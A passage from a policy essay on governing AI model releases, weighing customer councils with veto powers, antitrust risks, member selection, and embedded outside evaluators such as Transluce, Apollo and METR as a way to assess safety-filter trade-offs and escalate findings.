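If cloud hosts with their own models sat on a lab's council, what they learned there could cause legal as well as commercial trouble. Ball warns that labs risk breaking antitrust law if they share safety information directly, and concludes that a government or private body has to act as a go-between. A council could do something similar by having members send their comments separately to an independent secretary, who would remove prices and launch plans from the papers. Members would still need some idea of a release's date to advise on it, so companies with competing models might have to sit out those discussions.

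A veto is much harder to defend. If two cloud hosts held one, the lab's competitors would decide when its product reached the market. Competition authorities would probably want a law that expressly allowed this, however good the safety reasons were.

#### Choosing members

If the lab picks the council, it can pick people who agree with it. According to The Decoder, Anthropic proposes a rating and assignment system to prevent a similar problem with evaluators, "evaluator shopping", in which a company chooses the most lenient one. Similarly, an independent body could appoint the council's members. It could draw the small customers by lot from volunteers who spend less than a set amount with the lab, and replace them every two years.

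Public-health agencies, utilities and consumer groups could each nominate someone to speak for third parties. Council members would also need pay, since a company with five employees can't lend one of them for free. The lab shouldn't be able to cut off a member's access during the member's term, except for breaking the usage rules. Otherwise, small customers may be too nervous to criticise the lab.

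#### The largest buyers

Large buyers could overwhelm the appeals process without meaning to. If a bank's software automatically files 10,000 appeals about blocked debugging requests, the hospital firm's single appeal about an antibiotic could wait for weeks. The lab should group similar appeals together and sort them by urgency, regardless of how much each customer spends.

#### A veto against a rival

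Suppose a new model would take $200 million a month in sales from a cloud host's own product. A 30-day veto would save the host that money, and the host could surely find a safety concern to cite.

Requiring two objections would make it harder for deployers to block a release for commercial reasons. If each of the five deployers independently has a 10% chance of wanting to do so, there is a 41% chance that at least one will, but only an 8% chance that at least two will. The rule would also make it harder to block a release for honest reasons. If the model has a serious flaw and each deployer independently has a 30% chance of noticing it, requiring one objection stops the release 83% of the time, while requiring two stops it only 47% of the time.

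Another remedy is to send every veto to an independent referee. The veto would lapse unless the referee upheld it within three days. Rosenbacke and colleagues recommend a similar arrangement for the supervisor they propose, with a short emergency stop, which only an independent body can extend, and a fast right of appeal. But if a referee decides, the deployers' veto becomes little more than a right to demand an urgent review, and there is no obvious reason to limit that right to five large companies.

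### Evaluators as a substitute for customer seats

If an independent body has to judge customers' objections anyway, customers could give it their evidence. Labs have started to give such bodies access. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to permanent, employee-level access for outside evaluators (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*). Sam Altman then promised similar access at OpenAI.

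An evaluator could combine evidence from customers with evidence from inside the lab, which nobody else could do. Suppose 40 hospitals and their suppliers send it 1,000 blocked questions and note how urgent each one was. The evaluator has specialists check that the questions are harmless, then uses its access inside the lab to test a proposed exception for drug doses. It finds that the exception would unblock 600 of the questions but let through two more of every 1,000 simulated attacks. The hospitals couldn't have measured the increase in successful attacks, and the lab couldn't have known how urgent the questions were. The hospitals' wish for a looser filter wouldn't affect the attack test, but it would affect which questions they sent, so the evaluator should also draw its own random sample of questions.

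No evaluator has announced work like this. OpenAI's first assessments concentrate on alignment and on safeguards during training and internal use, according to the company's description in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). Accenture comes closest because it has business clients. But on the day Anthropic announced the Accenture deal, more than 100 researchers and others published an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (AI Evaluator Forum, 2026), which says that evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the labs. Accenture seems to fail this condition because it is a major customer. An independent evaluator that collects evidence from many customers would avoid the conflict, provided that it doesn't sell them anything either.

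#### What evaluators may see and publish

The access granted so far is narrower than what was promised. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, from Transluce, sets out unusually clear terms for a six-week project. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, takes no payment. OpenAI approves Transluce's staff, decides on any request for more access and can ask for redactions. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's.

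In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that none of the four evaluators could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seemed able to talk to employees. Apollo Research, one of the four, has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee who isn't on an approved list. OpenAI replied that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

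For customers' evidence, the rules on publication matter more than Slack. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but it can't ask Apollo to redact a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can also explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Under similar terms, an evaluator could probably publish the finding about the 600 questions, even if it had to leave out the attacks.

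#### Independence and timing

Evaluators who aren't customers also have incentives of their own. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) criticises the AI Evaluator Forum's independence standard, which Transluce uses when it reports its working conditions. The standard doesn't expressly bar a lab's competitor from controlling an evaluator. It also can't address the incentive to be lenient that evaluators have when they hope to be invited back.

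METR has shown that an evaluator can still disagree in public. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but said the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. This is encouraging, but it is only one example, and the two agreed about the overall danger.

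METR published this review on 5 November, almost four months after the date it covered. A review that slow would come too late for a release planned in three weeks. An evaluator that wanted to influence filters would have to collect customers' examples continuously and have its tests ready before the lab proposed a change.

#### Who would act on the findings

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if their findings carry little weight in decisions. Rosenbacke and colleagues go further, pointing out that evaluators with a desk and a right to publish still lack a bank supervisor's independent pay and power to give orders. They propose a fund that all the labs pay into, a written path for escalating concerns, and a supervisor who can halt a short list of actions, such as releasing a model above a stated capability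 level.

Part of that path exists at OpenAI. Transluce can take a dispute to executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release, or it can go directly to the committee. The committee will receive Transluce's full, unredacted findings. If an evaluator there studied filters as well as alignment, a hospital's evidence could reach people with the power to halt a release, and no customer would need a seat. At Anthropic, two executives still make ordinary release decisions. Amodei would give the final power to halt a release to government, which he argued in June should be able to block dangerous models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

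Evaluators would still be a poor replacement for advance notice, since the hospital firm has to fix its own software no matter who studies the filter. They also can't settle which trade-offs are fair. An evaluator can report that an exception unblocks 600 questions and lets through two more attacks in every 1,000, but the hospital and the public-health doctor may disagree about whether that is worth it, and both have a reasonable claim to be heard by whoever decides.
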